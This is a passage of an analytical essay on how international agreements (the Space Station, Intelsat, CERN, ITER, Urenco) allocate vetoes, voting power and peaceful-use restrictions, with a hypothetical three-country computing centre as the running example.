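Spradling reproduces the letters from the State Department's draft of March 1988. Under the American letter, "the United States has the right to use its elements", as well as resources from the infrastructure, "for national security purposes". The United States would also decide whether the agreement allowed such a use.

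In their reply, the European governments confirmed less than the American letter had claimed. They agreed that it "correctly states U.S. rights under the Agreement to decide" whether uses of American elements and infrastructure resources were permissible, but they did not repeat the words "national security". They added that their use of European elements would follow Article II of ESA's founding convention, which commits the agency to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes".

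The Japanese and Canadian replies contained the same confirmation but did not add a promise about either country's own elements. Washington was still discussing the Canadian reply, which was to quote Article 9.8(b), and was willing to write back confirming that it agreed on the point. By quoting the treaty, Canada could show that it was accepting only what the treaty already provided.

Spradling concludes that the replies avoided the question. The partners accepted that the United States could decide, but not that its decision to allow military work would be correct. A lawyer for the Pentagon could answer that the partners had read the first half of the American letter and had not objected to it. Their silence would make it hard for them to claim later that military use had surprised them, but it would not prove that they had adopted the American definition of "peaceful", because they had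 confirmed only the right to decide.

Spradling also says the American sentence about who decides was unnecessary because Article 9.8(b) already settled the matter. He is right about American elements, but for the infrastructure the article only prevents a provider from using its determination right to stop others. It does not expressly state who judges whether a partner's use of common power or Canadian equipment is peaceful. The letters filled this gap in favour of the United States, which was probably their most useful effect.

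He reports that the provisions survived unchanged into the letters signed on 29 September 1988. The Tractatenblad prints an interim arrangement that most of the partners signed that day, but not the letters. This account of the precise differences between the replies therefore relies on the March draft, and the signed wording may differ.

### The legal weight of a letter

A letter between governments can bind them as firmly as a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard statement of the rules, covers written agreements between states whatever they are called, including those made up of several related documents. The United States is not a party to the convention, but the State Department regularly treats many of its terms as customary law. On this view, an exchange of letters is binding if the governments meant to commit themselves.

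The station letters' relationship to the main agreement is harder to determine. Article 3 defines "this Agreement" as the agreement and its annex, which do not include the letters. Spradling gives an argument on each side. If a letter explains a provision of the treaty, it should have roughly the same standing as the treaty. But if governments choose to put a matter in a mere letter, they imply that it is less important.

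Under the Vienna Convention, lawyers interpreting a treaty should take into account documents that some parties made in connection with concluding it, if the other parties accepted them as related to the treaty. The letters could then help to show what Article 9 means without being part of it. The American letter would have some weight as evidence that the partners knew about planned military use. The replies would also count as evidence, including the fact that they do not mention national security.

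Whether the letters had legal force mattered little to the United States, because Article 9.8(b) gave it the right to judge uses of its own laboratory either way. It mattered even less to the partners, because the letters gave them no power to refuse. The letters mattered more in domestic politics, because they let the Pentagon show that it had secured its access and let the other governments keep the subject out of the treaty.

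### Canada's infrastructure and its buy-out clause

Canada supplied a mobile servicing centre, a maintenance depot for it and a dexterous manipulator (a robot for delicate work). All of Canada's equipment in orbit was infrastructure. Europe and Japan could keep military experiments out of their laboratories, but Canada had no laboratory. If the United States wanted to use the Canadian equipment to assemble a missile-defence sensor, the exception in Article 9.8(b) prevented Canada from objecting that the work was not peaceful.

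The exception prevented suppliers of infrastructure from controlling work throughout the station. Every laboratory needed power and servicing, so with a right to refuse, Canada could have stopped an American project in the American laboratory by withholding a repair. The exception also protected the smaller partners, because the United States could otherwise have cut off electricity to a European experiment.

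This arrangement put Canada at a political disadvantage because its equipment served the whole station. If the United States ran a command post in its own module, Europe could tell critics that its laboratory had no part in it, but Canada could not say the same of its equipment. Spradling doubts that Europe's argument would have convinced many people, given how closely the modules depended on one another.

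The Canadian government had tried to get better terms. In January 1987 Frank Oberle, the minister of state for science and technology, reportedly said that Canada would withdraw if the United States carried out operational military activities on the station. Canada also did not get a binding way to settle disputes, although Edward Lee, a legal adviser at the foreign ministry, had said in September 1987 that it would be "clearly imprudent if not irresponsible" to join without one.

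Canada obtained a special withdrawal clause. Any state could leave on one year's notice, but if Canada gave notice, for whatever reason, it and the United States had to start negotiating a withdrawal agreement at once. If that agreement transferred the Canadian elements to the United States, it had to provide adequate compensation. Canada had to ensure that the United States could keep using the equipment, and had to hand over the drawings, software, spare parts and tools needed to do so.

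The clause assumes a transfer without requiring one, and it does not name a price or a method for setting it. This is weaker than the obligation on NASA to buy Canada out that Spradling describes. Canada would also be negotiating after it had promised to keep its equipment usable. The clause let the government tell voters that it could leave without forfeiting the whole investment, but it did not let Canada stop the military work, because the robots would remain on the station and in use.

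### When the partners failed to agree

The signed rule did not specify what would happen if a partner objected to a use that another had judged peaceful. Each year, every partner submitted a five-year plan for its use of the station to a panel that made decisions by consensus. If the plan stayed within the partner's share, did not interfere with others and caused no technical problem, the panel approved it automatically. Otherwise, the partners had to negotiate.

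Disputes that the panel could not resolve went to the Multilateral Coordination Board, which included all the agencies. The board also aimed for consensus. If it could not reach one, its chairman, a NASA associate administrator, could decide, and the partners could not formally appeal. ESA could make the final decision only on European elements that did not affect the crewed station.

Spradling applies these rules to an American military command post. ESA could refuse its assent in the panel and again in the board, but NASA's chairman would then approve the plan. The European governments could demand talks with the US government, which had to agree to hold them. But the case would go to arbitration only if the US government consented. Without that consent, Europe would have to accept the command post or withdraw.

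He adds that Washington could use the same final say to block any partner's project it disliked, which would mean the Americans had recovered through the memoranda the veto they gave up in the treaty. This is probably an overstatement, because Article 4 makes the memoranda subject to the main agreement and Article 9 lets Europe judge whether an experiment in the European laboratory is peaceful. NASA would have needed some other ground, such as safety or a shortage of power. Since its chairman would also decide whether that ground was good enough, the veto was narrower than in the February draft but had not disappeared.

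### The 1998 agreement with Russia

In December 1993 Russia accepted an invitation to join, and the partners signed a new agreement on 29 January 1998. By then the 1988 agreement had entered into force only between the United States and Japan. The other signatories had been following it provisionally, as far as their own laws allowed.

The new text is in the schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Article 9.3(b) repeats the right to determine whether a use is peaceful, and the infrastructure exception, word for word. Article 14 still requires the whole station, including any later additions, to remain civil. Disputes go to arbitration only if the partners concerned agree. Canada kept its withdrawal clause, though the list of what it must hand over if it withdraws now begins with "hardware".

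The United States had wanted the right to decide whether uses of its own modules were peaceful, so that it could do research on defenses against Soviet missiles. When Russia joined, the wording of the rule stayed the same, but Russia could now make that decision for its own modules, and the United States could not overrule it by citing a different view of "peaceful". If the United States had secured a special right for itself in 1987, it would have had to ask Russia to accept an inferior position or give up that right.

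The 1998 agreement tightened the rule on use by non-partners. Under the 1988 rule, a non-partner that wanted to use a laboratory needed consent from the partner that supplied it and, on the crewed station, from the United States. The other partners only had to be told. The 1998 agreement requires consensus among all the partners. Canada could therefore stop Russia from renting laboratory space to a company from a non-partner state, but it could not block Russia's own military research.

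It is less clear whether the letters still apply. They confirmed rights under the 1988 agreement, which the new agreement replaced when it entered into force in March 2001, so they would no longer relate to an agreement in force. The title page of the US Department of State's *Space Station* (1998), the official American edition, lists the agreement, its annex and an interim arrangement, but no letters. If the governments renewed the exchange, they left it out of that publication. A partner's right to judge the use of its own element does not depend on the letters, but the United States' claim to judge its own use of the infrastructure would be somewhat weaker without them.

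Research with military sponsors has since flown in both American and partner elements. From 2006, astronauts in the American laboratory tested small free-flying satellites developed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The tests included formation flying, which is useful for both civil and military spacecraft. Under Article 9, only the United States had to determine that the work was peaceful.

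The US Naval Research Laboratory built an ocean camera called HICO with sponsorship from the Office of Naval Research, and a Japanese cargo craft carried it to the station in 2009. HICO was designed to study coastal waters, including their depth and clarity, which matter both to marine biologists and to navies planning landings. It operated from the outdoor platform of the Japanese laboratory, so Japan had the right to judge its use and evidently did not stop it. A strict test based on who paid would have excluded both projects. However, Japan had passed a law in 2008 that allowed defensive uses of space, so its tolerance of HICO in 2009 does not show what it would have accepted in 1988.

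### Were the partners "along for the ride"?

Spradling concluded in his thesis that the United States could carry out military activities largely as it saw fit, subject to Congress and its own policy makers, and that "the partners are simply along for the ride". This is a fair description of the American laboratory and the shared infrastructure. The Pentagon's March 1988 list of proposed experiments strengthens his case, because most of them would have taken place in the infrastructure, for example at the viewing ports of the resource nodes. The American laboratory also duplicated much of what the European and Japanese ones could do. Europe and Japan could therefore refuse access mainly to laboratories that the Pentagon did not need.

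Their right to refuse still had some value. A Japanese minister could promise parliament to keep weapons research out of the Japanese laboratory, and he had the legal power to do so. Under the February draft, he could not even have promised that Japan would control its own civil research. For a billion dollars, this was a reasonable bargain if Japan wanted a laboratory in orbit, but a poor one if it wanted to keep the whole station civil.

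The station negotiators who later defended "constructive ambiguity" would say that the alternative was no station. Spradling partly agrees, accepting that there would probably have been no agreement without the compromises. Ferrazzani and Farand (2014) go further in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)*, arguing that the partners were right to arrange their commitments in three tiers, with the governments' agreement at the top, and that it was still serving them after more than 25 years.

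That record counts in favour of the drafting, but it is a weak test of the rule on peaceful use. The partners may have avoided a serious dispute because the Pentagon had little reason to start one. Spradling expected little operational military use because the station's orbit and altitude were nearly useless for most military missions, a crewed command post would have been vulnerable to attack, and the Pentagon doubted it could keep its data secret there. Reagan-era plans for missile defence were also scaled back before the station flew.

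The ambiguity was also narrower than the negotiators' phrase suggests, because they left "peaceful" vague but specified who would decide whether a use of each laboratory was peaceful. In their replies to the American letter, the partners likewise confirmed a right to decide without endorsing a definition. This method suits partners that have their own laboratories. It gave Canada much less, since the equipment it supplied served the other partners' laboratories, where another government decided what counted as peaceful.

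## Voting shares, vetoes and the final say

On the space station, NASA's chairman could decide when the partners failed to agree. The United States had less power under the 1964 agreement that founded Intelsat, the satellite network. It could block any important decision, but it needed other members' votes to pass one. The agreement does not mention a veto, so the members' actual powers have to be calculated from the voting rules.

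### Ways to control a decision

Arden, Brava and Corin could give Brava an *explicit veto* over military use of their computing centre by writing that no military job may run without its consent. They could instead require *unanimity*, which would give a veto to all three and to every country that joins later. Under a two-thirds rule, Brava and Corin together have a blocking minority, but Arden can overcome it by winning over either of them. With an explicit veto, Brava could still block military jobs if Corin changed its mind.

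Unanimity is usually stricter than *consensus*, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects. If Corin's delegate misses the meeting, the other two can reach a consensus without him, but they can't claim that all three countries agreed.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens if the partners decide nothing. If the agreement bans military jobs unless the partners approve them, Brava can use its veto to keep Arden's tank-spotting software off the machines. If the agreement allows every job unless the partners forbid it, Brava's veto doesn't help, because Arden can veto a ban and keep running the software. A partner with the final say can decide the matter under either rule.

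Corin's engineers run the machines, so Corin also has *operating control* over the many questions the partners never vote on. The partners can instruct the engineers only on matters that reach the council.

### The American share of Intelsat

The United States could have built a satellite system alone. Hadshar (2025) explains in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that Washington wanted partners largely for prestige in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Washington also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

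American officials still expected to lead. According to Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, they told Soviet delegates that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because they expected developing countries to favour one vote per state.

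Each member's votes equalled its *quota*, the percentage of the cost it paid. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Hadshar puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1 per cent and says it could never fall below 50.5. The first figure is probably a slip for 61. Later members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. That would reduce a share of 60.1 per cent to 49.9, below Hadshar's minimum, but a share of 61 per cent only to 50.6. The annex in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) also gives the American quota as 61.0, and with that figure the nineteen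 quotas add up to exactly 100.

The committee that governed Intelsat settled ordinary questions by a majority of the votes cast. The United States could therefore win every such vote alone with 50.6 per cent, but would have lost with 49.9 per cent if all the others had voted against it.

However, the United States could not hold a meeting alone. A quorum required members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 8.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent of the votes, so a European boycott could not stop a meeting that those three and the United States attended.

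### The 12.5-point rule

Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a majority, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the charges to users and the financial terms for new members. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote. The United States, the largest member, at first had 61 per cent, so the threshold was 73.5 per cent. The other members together had 39 per cent and could approve none of these decisions without the United States.

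Hadshar attributes this veto to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 per cent, but the United States would have kept it even if its share had fallen well below that. The others could overrule the United States only if they had at least 12.5 points more than it did, which was possible only if the American share fell to 43.75 per cent or less. Staying above 50 per cent gave the United States the more valuable power to pass ordinary decisions without any ally.

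The requirement for some of these decisions fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within sixty days of a proposal. The lower requirement applied to the type of satellite for worldwide service, and to budget items, contracts and launches for the first satellites and for basic global coverage, which the members hoped to achieve in late 1967.

These early choices mattered a great deal to the US government. It wanted geosynchronous satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth, because they could serve developing countries cheaply. The US military also preferred the simple ground stations that these satellites allowed. The American telephone company AT&T was working on a different system of many satellites in lower orbits, which would mainly have served rich countries.

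### The Banzhaf index

The European governments negotiated as a bloc to increase their bargaining power. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. According to the annex, the European members, including Vatican City, had 30.5 per cent of the votes, and the other three had 8.5 per cent.

The United States and Europe together had 91.5 per cent of the votes, enough to pass anything under the 12.5-point rule. The United States with Canada, Japan and Australia had only 69.5 per cent, four points short. Europe therefore had the same power to block decisions as the United States, with half as many votes. The votes of Canada, Japan and Australia could never change the result.

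After sixty days the threshold fell to 69.5 per cent, exactly the combined share of the United States and those three countries. The United States could now reach it with the support of either group, so Europe lost its veto. Without Europe, however, the United States needed all three countries. If Japan withheld its 2 per cent, the United States had to find the missing votes in Europe.

The *Banzhaf index* measures how often a voter could change the result by switching its vote. To compute it, one lists every combination of voters that can pass a decision and marks, in each combination, every voter whose departure would make the decision fail. A voter's index is its share of all the marks.

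Two combinations could pass a decision under the 12.5-point rule: the United States with Europe, and those two with the other three countries. Only the United States and Europe were needed in each combination, so they get two of the four marks each, or 50 per cent.

After sixty days, the United States could also pass a decision with Canada, Japan and Australia, which brought the number of possible combinations to three. The United States now gets three marks because it was necessary in all of them. Europe gets one mark and the group of three countries gets one, because each was necessary only when it was the United States' sole partner.

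| Intelsat rule, 1964 | Votes needed | United States | Europe | Canada, Japan and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | – | 61% | 30.5% | 8.5% |
| Index for ordinary decisions | More than half of votes cast | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Index for the fourteen listed kinds | 73.5% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Index for some of these after sixty days | 69.5% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Europe could match the United States only if its members stayed together. When Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States, it needed only four more points. Britain, France or Germany could supply them alone, and Italy and Switzerland could supply them together.

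The index changes considerably if every country votes separately. Members with less than 1.5 per cent had to combine to get a seat on the committee, so this calculation treats the ten smallest European members as sharing one. Under the 12.5-point rule, the United States then has an index of 53.7 per cent, the European members together have 35.7 per cent, and Canada, Japan and Australia together have 10.6 per cent. By voting as a bloc, the Europeans increased their own power and left those three countries with none.

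The index treats every combination of voters as equally likely, which is unrealistic among allies who agree on most things. It also leaves out threats, favours and technical knowledge. It is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a government actually had, though it is good for showing what a voting rule makes possible.

### What new members did to the vetoes

Europe's veto was likely to weaken as Intelsat grew. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they could supply the 12.5 points with Canada, Japan and Australia, without European votes. Argentina, Brazil and India had joined by the end of 1965. The Philippines followed in November 1966, according to the Supreme Court E-Library's *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964).

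New members also changed the effect of the sixty-day rule. Every newcomer reduced the founders' shares, so the first to join, however small, pushed the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia below 8.5 per cent. From then on, those three countries needed at least one more vote to replace Europe's.

The Europeans had some protection, because the quotas and financial terms of new members were among the fourteen kinds of decision, and the sixty-day exception did not apply to these decisions. A united Europe could have refused to admit new members with enough votes to end its veto. But it would have had to explain to developing countries why it was keeping them out of a system the founders had promised to open to all nations.

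### Comsat as voter and manager

The United States also had operating control through its member in Intelsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company established under a 1962 act of Congress. The 1964 agreement made Comsat the manager of the whole system, subject to the committee's policies. Comsat drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose the contractors. Contracts worth more than $500,000 needed the committee's approval.

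The other members had one useful check on Comsat as manager. Setting its pay for running the system was one of the fourteen kinds of decision, so the European members could refuse to approve it if they voted together.

Comsat was a private company, but a secret memorandum in the National Archives describes US officials discussing what instructions to give it for a vote on a European proposal for regional satellites. A Comsat executive had recommended voting in favour, but one of the officials was inclined to disagree.

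The United States could also influence its partners through its rockets, which Intelsat's rules did not cover. A European government could win a vote for a regional satellite and still need an American rocket to launch it. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* refers to a December 1970 letter in which Comsat's president raised concerns with the State Department about American launches of other countries' regional satellites.

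Hadshar reports that the committee took most of its decisions unanimously. This is partly to be expected, since under the agreement members were to seek unanimity before they voted. The voting rules could still have mattered, because a member that knows it would lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand, and members gain little by proposing something that another is certain to block. An American negotiator later told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" in those years, which is hard to reconcile with a committee of equals.

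### The 40 per cent cap

The founders had agreed to replace the 1964 arrangements and aimed to do so by January 1970. The old terms stayed in force until they settled on new ones, so any delay favoured the United States. Hadshar writes that the United States tried to prolong the interim period as long as possible. The permanent agreement took effect only in February 1973.

Under Article IX of the permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), no member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Any excess was split equally among the other governors, so the smallest shares grew most in proportion. For example, if the United States were entitled to 52 per cent on a board of twenty, the other nineteen governors would split the extra 12 points and gain about 0.63 each. A governor with 1.5 per cent would then have 2.13 per cent.

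The cap alone would have left the American veto intact. Important decisions needed the support of at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, and the other governors had only 60 per cent if the United States used its full 40. But the agreement also let a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States. It needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision, and it could no longer pass anything alone.

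The members also gave some decisions about use to the Assembly of Parties, where every state had one vote, instead of the board. Intelsat could provide specialised services for any non-military purpose, but only if two thirds of the states present and voting in the Assembly authorised them. A government that wanted such a service therefore had to persuade many small countries that it was permissible, however large that government's share of the satellite traffic.

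Members could still argue about which majority applied. On the board, the chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural. Two thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule him. This prevented the largest users from getting round the rules by outvoting the others on how to classify a question.

### The CERN and ITER councils

CERN gives every member state one vote in its Council, although members pay according to national income. Ordinary questions need a simple majority of the states voting, and the budget needs two thirds of those voting. Approving a new programme or appointing a Director-General requires two thirds of all member states. If such a decision directly concerns one programme, the majority must also include two thirds of the states that take part in it. In a council of twelve, any five states could block a new accelerator, but the richest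 state could not block it alone.

Individual CERN member states can veto a few decisions. Every member must agree before a new one can join. CERN may also set a spending limit for a programme's initial period and a maximum share of the programme's cost for any one state. Any participating state can then block a change to either figure by voting against it. A government that joins a programme expecting to pay at most a fifth of the cost can therefore block an increase in that maximum.

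A state can also stay out of most programmes. It then pays nothing towards them and can vote on their ordinary business only when the matter directly affects a programme it takes part in. The original convention, in the FCDO copy, was similar but let a state vote on any facility it had helped pay for. A member normally loses its vote when it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined.

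ITER, the fusion project, weights its members' votes by contribution. Members must decide unanimously on the policy on peaceful use, new members and changes in how they share the costs, among other matters. For all other decisions, Article 6, as reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*, requires them to seek consensus before voting. The agreement leaves the weights and the necessary majority to the council's rules of procedure, which the members must adopt unanimously.

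How votes are divided and what majority is required greatly affect each member's power. Euratom, the European member of ITER, pays about 45 per cent of the construction costs, and each of the other six members pays about 9 per cent. If votes followed these shares and a simple majority were enough, Euratom would need only one partner to pass a decision, while the other six could pass one without it only if they all agreed. Euratom's Banzhaf index, which measures how often a member's vote is decisive, would be 84 per cent, and each of the others would have less than 3 per cent.

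If the council instead requires two thirds, Euratom gains a veto but needs three partners to pass anything. Its index falls to 41 per cent, and each of the others rises to almost 10 per cent. A large contributor that mainly wants to get proposals passed may therefore prefer a rule that gives it no veto.

Euratom has a further power that does not depend on its votes. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, decisions on matters covered by Article 14, which deals with public health and safety, need the consent of the "Host Party". The agreement gives that title to Euratom and calls France, where the reactor stands, the "Host State". This asymmetric veto is well justified because an accident would harm people near the site first. It does not give Euratom general control over the research.

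### Whether vetoes are worth their cost

A veto limits the worst that can happen to a government that joins. Even if Brava is fairly sure that Arden will never use their computing centre for weapons work, it could not recover its quarter of the money if it were wrong, because the money has been spent on machines it shares with two other countries. With a veto over military use, Brava can contribute without predicting the policy of every future government in Arden. The lead partner has a similar interest in a veto, since a majority of small contributors could otherwise spend its money on projects it dislikes.

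Intelsat is weak evidence that vetoes bring partners in, though, because the Europeans might have accepted worse terms. Hadshar writes that they considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. At CERN, governments have joined and paid for an expensive laboratory without individual vetoes over most of its decisions. However, they had already agreed to ban military work, and each can block a change to that ban. Majority votes on budgets are easier to accept when the majority can't change the laboratory's purpose.

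The main argument against vetoes is that they cause deadlock, which can favour some partners over others. If the partners cannot agree on next year's electricity contract, the centre loses power for everyone, but a deadlock over replacing a chip supplier keeps the present supplier in place, as its home country wanted. Intelsat's founders evidently worried about delay, since they relaxed the 12.5-point rule for urgent decisions.

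A veto also allows *hold-out demands*, in which a partner refuses something it does not mind in order to obtain something else. Suppose a new cooling system would save Arden and Brava $50 million and cost Corin nothing. If the decision must be unanimous, Corin can demand that a Corinian company build the system for an extra $30 million, and the others would still gain by agreeing. Under a two-thirds rule, Arden and Brava could ignore the demand and approve the system without Corin.

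Intelsat's sixty-day rule reduced this danger. A European government that wanted more contracts for its own industry could delay a satellite for two months, but the United States could then look for the votes elsewhere. The agreement also required the committee and Comsat to spread work among the members roughly in line with their quotas when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This gave the Europeans part of what they might otherwise have demanded in return for their votes.

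This kind of time limit suits contracts and repairs much better than use restrictions. If Brava's consent to military use were no longer needed after sixty days, Arden could get around the restriction by waiting. Partners who want a restriction to last should require unanimity to loosen it, as CERN does, and decide purchases by majority vote. They will still disagree about borderline cases, such as a software upgrade that also makes military work easier, so they need to agree in advance on who decides which rule applies.

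## Control over what leaves the installation: uranium, weather data and navigation signals

Brava's veto over military jobs applies only inside the computing centre. To control results that Arden takes home, the partners need a way to stop uses outside the centre.

European governments have tried three methods of controlling what leaves a shared installation. The owners of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, can refuse to deliver its product. EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite organisation, agreed to cut off some of its data in a crisis. The European Union encrypted one signal of its navigation system, Galileo, and controls who receives the keys.

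### The Treaty of Almelo

Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so a buyer with its own centrifuges can enrich reactor fuel further.

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed at Almelo in March 1970 to pool their centrifuge work. The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), set up a Joint Committee with one representative from each country. The committee takes "all its decisions by unanimous vote". It decides on proposals to export equipment or enriched material outside the three countries, or to transfer the technology. It also approves the sites of major plants and any change in who owns the joint companies,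 and the companies must follow its directives.

Each government therefore has a veto over sales to the rest of the world. In the late 1970s, the Dutch used theirs to hold up a contract to supply Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They were bargaining for stricter control of the plutonium that Brazil's reactors would produce, but eventually let the sale go ahead.

The veto is much weaker among the three partners. Uranium sent from the German plant at Gronau to a British customer stays within the three countries' combined territory, so the export rule doesn't apply. The companies must also use their "best endeavours" to meet orders from customers in any of the three countries. If they lack the money to expand, they must still meet the order once the customer's country provides the missing finance.

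Under Article VI, the governments must ensure that material, equipment and information from the collaboration do not help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. They must also ensure that the joint companies do not produce weapons-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or other explosive devices.

Article VI does not mention peaceful purposes. Read literally, it leaves Britain, which already had nuclear weapons in 1970, considerable freedom to use the uranium for military purposes. Urenco could make fuel for a British submarine, because a reactor is not an explosive device. Britain could also buy low-enriched uranium and enrich it for warheads in its own plant, since Article VI only stops the joint companies from doing this. The preamble counts against using the uranium for warheads, because it refers to supplying uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture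 of nuclear weapons". But a preamble is a weak basis for a ban that the partners could have written into Article VI.

If a partner leaves the treaty, these restrictions and the inspections that verify them still apply to it until the governments agree on a replacement.

### Conditions attached to the technology

When Urenco's technology spread to other countries, the three governments attached conditions to it. France joined the collaboration through the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005. The treaty's preamble, published by the UK government, notes that the French company Areva intended to enrich uranium for purposes other than producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, which is close to the wording of the Treaty of Almelo.

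The United States accepted stricter terms when it signed the Washington Agreement in 1992 to allow a Urenco plant on American soil. *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (umweltFAIRaendern, 2012) reproduces the text. The Paris Agreement of 2011, which the Laka Foundation has published, added France as a party and covered a plant that Areva planned in Idaho. Both agreements limit the technology, the uranium enriched with it and certain materials made from that uranium to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes".

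American officials call such uranium *obligated*, meaning that the United States has promised a foreign government that it will be used only for peaceful purposes. The obligation stays with the uranium when the plant sells it to an electricity company, even though the company had no part in the negotiations. The United States accepted a broader restriction on a plant in New Mexico than Britain had accepted on its own plant at Capenhurst.

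### Whether Urenco's uranium may help to make tritium

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of American nuclear weapons. It decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so the Department of Energy needs a continuing supply. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, produces it in the Watts Bar reactor. TVA places rods containing lithium among the fuel and removes them after about eighteen months. A government plant in South Carolina then extracts the tritium.

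The uranium heats water to make electricity and supplies the neutrons that turn lithium into tritium, but it never enters a weapon. In 2006 and 2010, Urenco's American subsidiary signed contracts to supply TVA with enriched uranium, which raised the question of whether Watts Bar could use it. Garvey examined this question for Edward Markey, then a congressman, in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (2012). GAO, Congress's audit office, examined it at length in *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014).

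One clause in the Washington Agreement limits the enriched uranium to peaceful, non-explosive purposes. Another puts the same limit on any "special nuclear material" produced through the use of that uranium. The agreement defines special nuclear material as plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, so tritium is not included.

GAO sets out a narrow and a broad reading of the agreement. Under the narrow reading, nobody may put the uranium in a weapon or use it to make plutonium for one, but the agreement does not prohibit making tritium. Supporters of this reading can argue that the clause on special nuclear material would be pointless if the clause on uranium already ruled out every military use. Under the broad reading, using the uranium to make any weapons material breaks the promise, and the clause on special nuclear material only emphasises one example.

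The broad reading is better because it gives the clause on special nuclear material a purpose. Every uranium-fuelled power reactor produces some plutonium, even if its owner wants only electricity. Such an owner has used the uranium peacefully, so only a separate rule stops a government from later taking the plutonium for a bomb. Tritium at Watts Bar is different because TVA inserts the lithium rods to supply the weapons programme, and that use of the uranium is hard to call peaceful.

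But the broad reading is difficult to limit. GAO notes that it might also forbid military work from using electricity generated with obligated uranium. If an enrichment plant ran on such electricity, the uranium it produced might then be obligated too. The old government plant at Paducah, Kentucky, avoided this problem only because its power came from coal.

Urenco took the narrow view. In July 2005 its managers told the Joint Committee that supplying any of TVA's reactors would be consistent with the Washington Agreement. According to a Urenco legal memorandum cited by GAO, the committee confirmed that special nuclear material from the plant was for peaceful purposes, and participants discussed the fact that tritium is not special nuclear material. Company officials said the committee placed no restrictions on the contract and did not distinguish between reactors that made tritium and those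 that did not.

That the committee did not object is evidence that the three governments were willing to let the fuel be used at Watts Bar, though this account comes from the company that wanted to sell the fuel. The committee may instead have wanted to avoid the question. State Department officials replied that a private company's opinion is irrelevant to interpreting an agreement between governments.

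The Department of Energy has kept Urenco's uranium out of tritium production anyway. Its contract with TVA requires unobligated fuel in any reactor that makes tritium, and the department pays the extra cost. The US government has thus applied the restriction on itself more strictly than the governments entitled to enforce it seem to have asked.

Many countries hold uranium that they have promised the United States to use only for peaceful purposes. State Department officials feared that if the United States made tritium with Urenco's uranium, those countries could claim the right to make tritium with American uranium. In 1998 several government agencies had also recommended unobligated fuel, to keep civil and military nuclear work apart. The agencies assumed that the United States had plenty of it, but the last American company that could enrich such uranium stopped production in May 2013.

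The drafters could have avoided the dispute with wording like that in an agreement with Australia on laser enrichment, which bans "any military purpose" and covers by-products such as tritium. The president told Congress in 1999 that this wording ruled out tritium production.

### Swapping obligations on paper

Uranium from different suppliers is interchangeable, so the Department of Energy carries out *obligation exchanges*, swapping, for example, a ton of obligated uranium for a ton of unobligated uranium of the same type. The owners change their inventory records without moving any uranium.

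The fuel at Watts Bar could therefore contain uranium enriched in a foreign centrifuge, while the promise of peaceful use applies to a ton stored elsewhere. The swap does not increase the total amount of uranium free for military use, even though it looks like evasion. Swapping would work poorly if the partners cared about a particular object, such as a centrifuge with a secret design.

Such swaps also cannot replace a missing supply, because someone must have unobligated uranium to exchange. The GAO's *NNSA Should Clarify Long-Term Uranium Enrichment Mission Needs* (2018) described plans to make the stock last until about 2038 to 2041, partly by diluting highly enriched uranium. GAO's *Actions Needed to Enhance Cost Reporting and Economic Analysis* (2026) reported that the estimate had moved to the 2040s by August 2026. The United States still could not enrich uranium for national security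 purposes, including fuel for the reactors that make tritium.

Washington is therefore paying for a separate source. The American Nuclear Society's *NNSA awards BWXT $1.5B defense fuels contract* reports that the contract will fund a pilot centrifuge plant in Tennessee, as a step towards a domestic supply of unobligated uranium. POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports that Urenco's plant in New Mexico, the country's only commercial enrichment plant, can meet about a third of American demand, and that the company plans to enlarge it by nearly half. A promise of peaceful use can evidently impose large costs even if no party uses a veto.

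### Britain's request for submarine fuel

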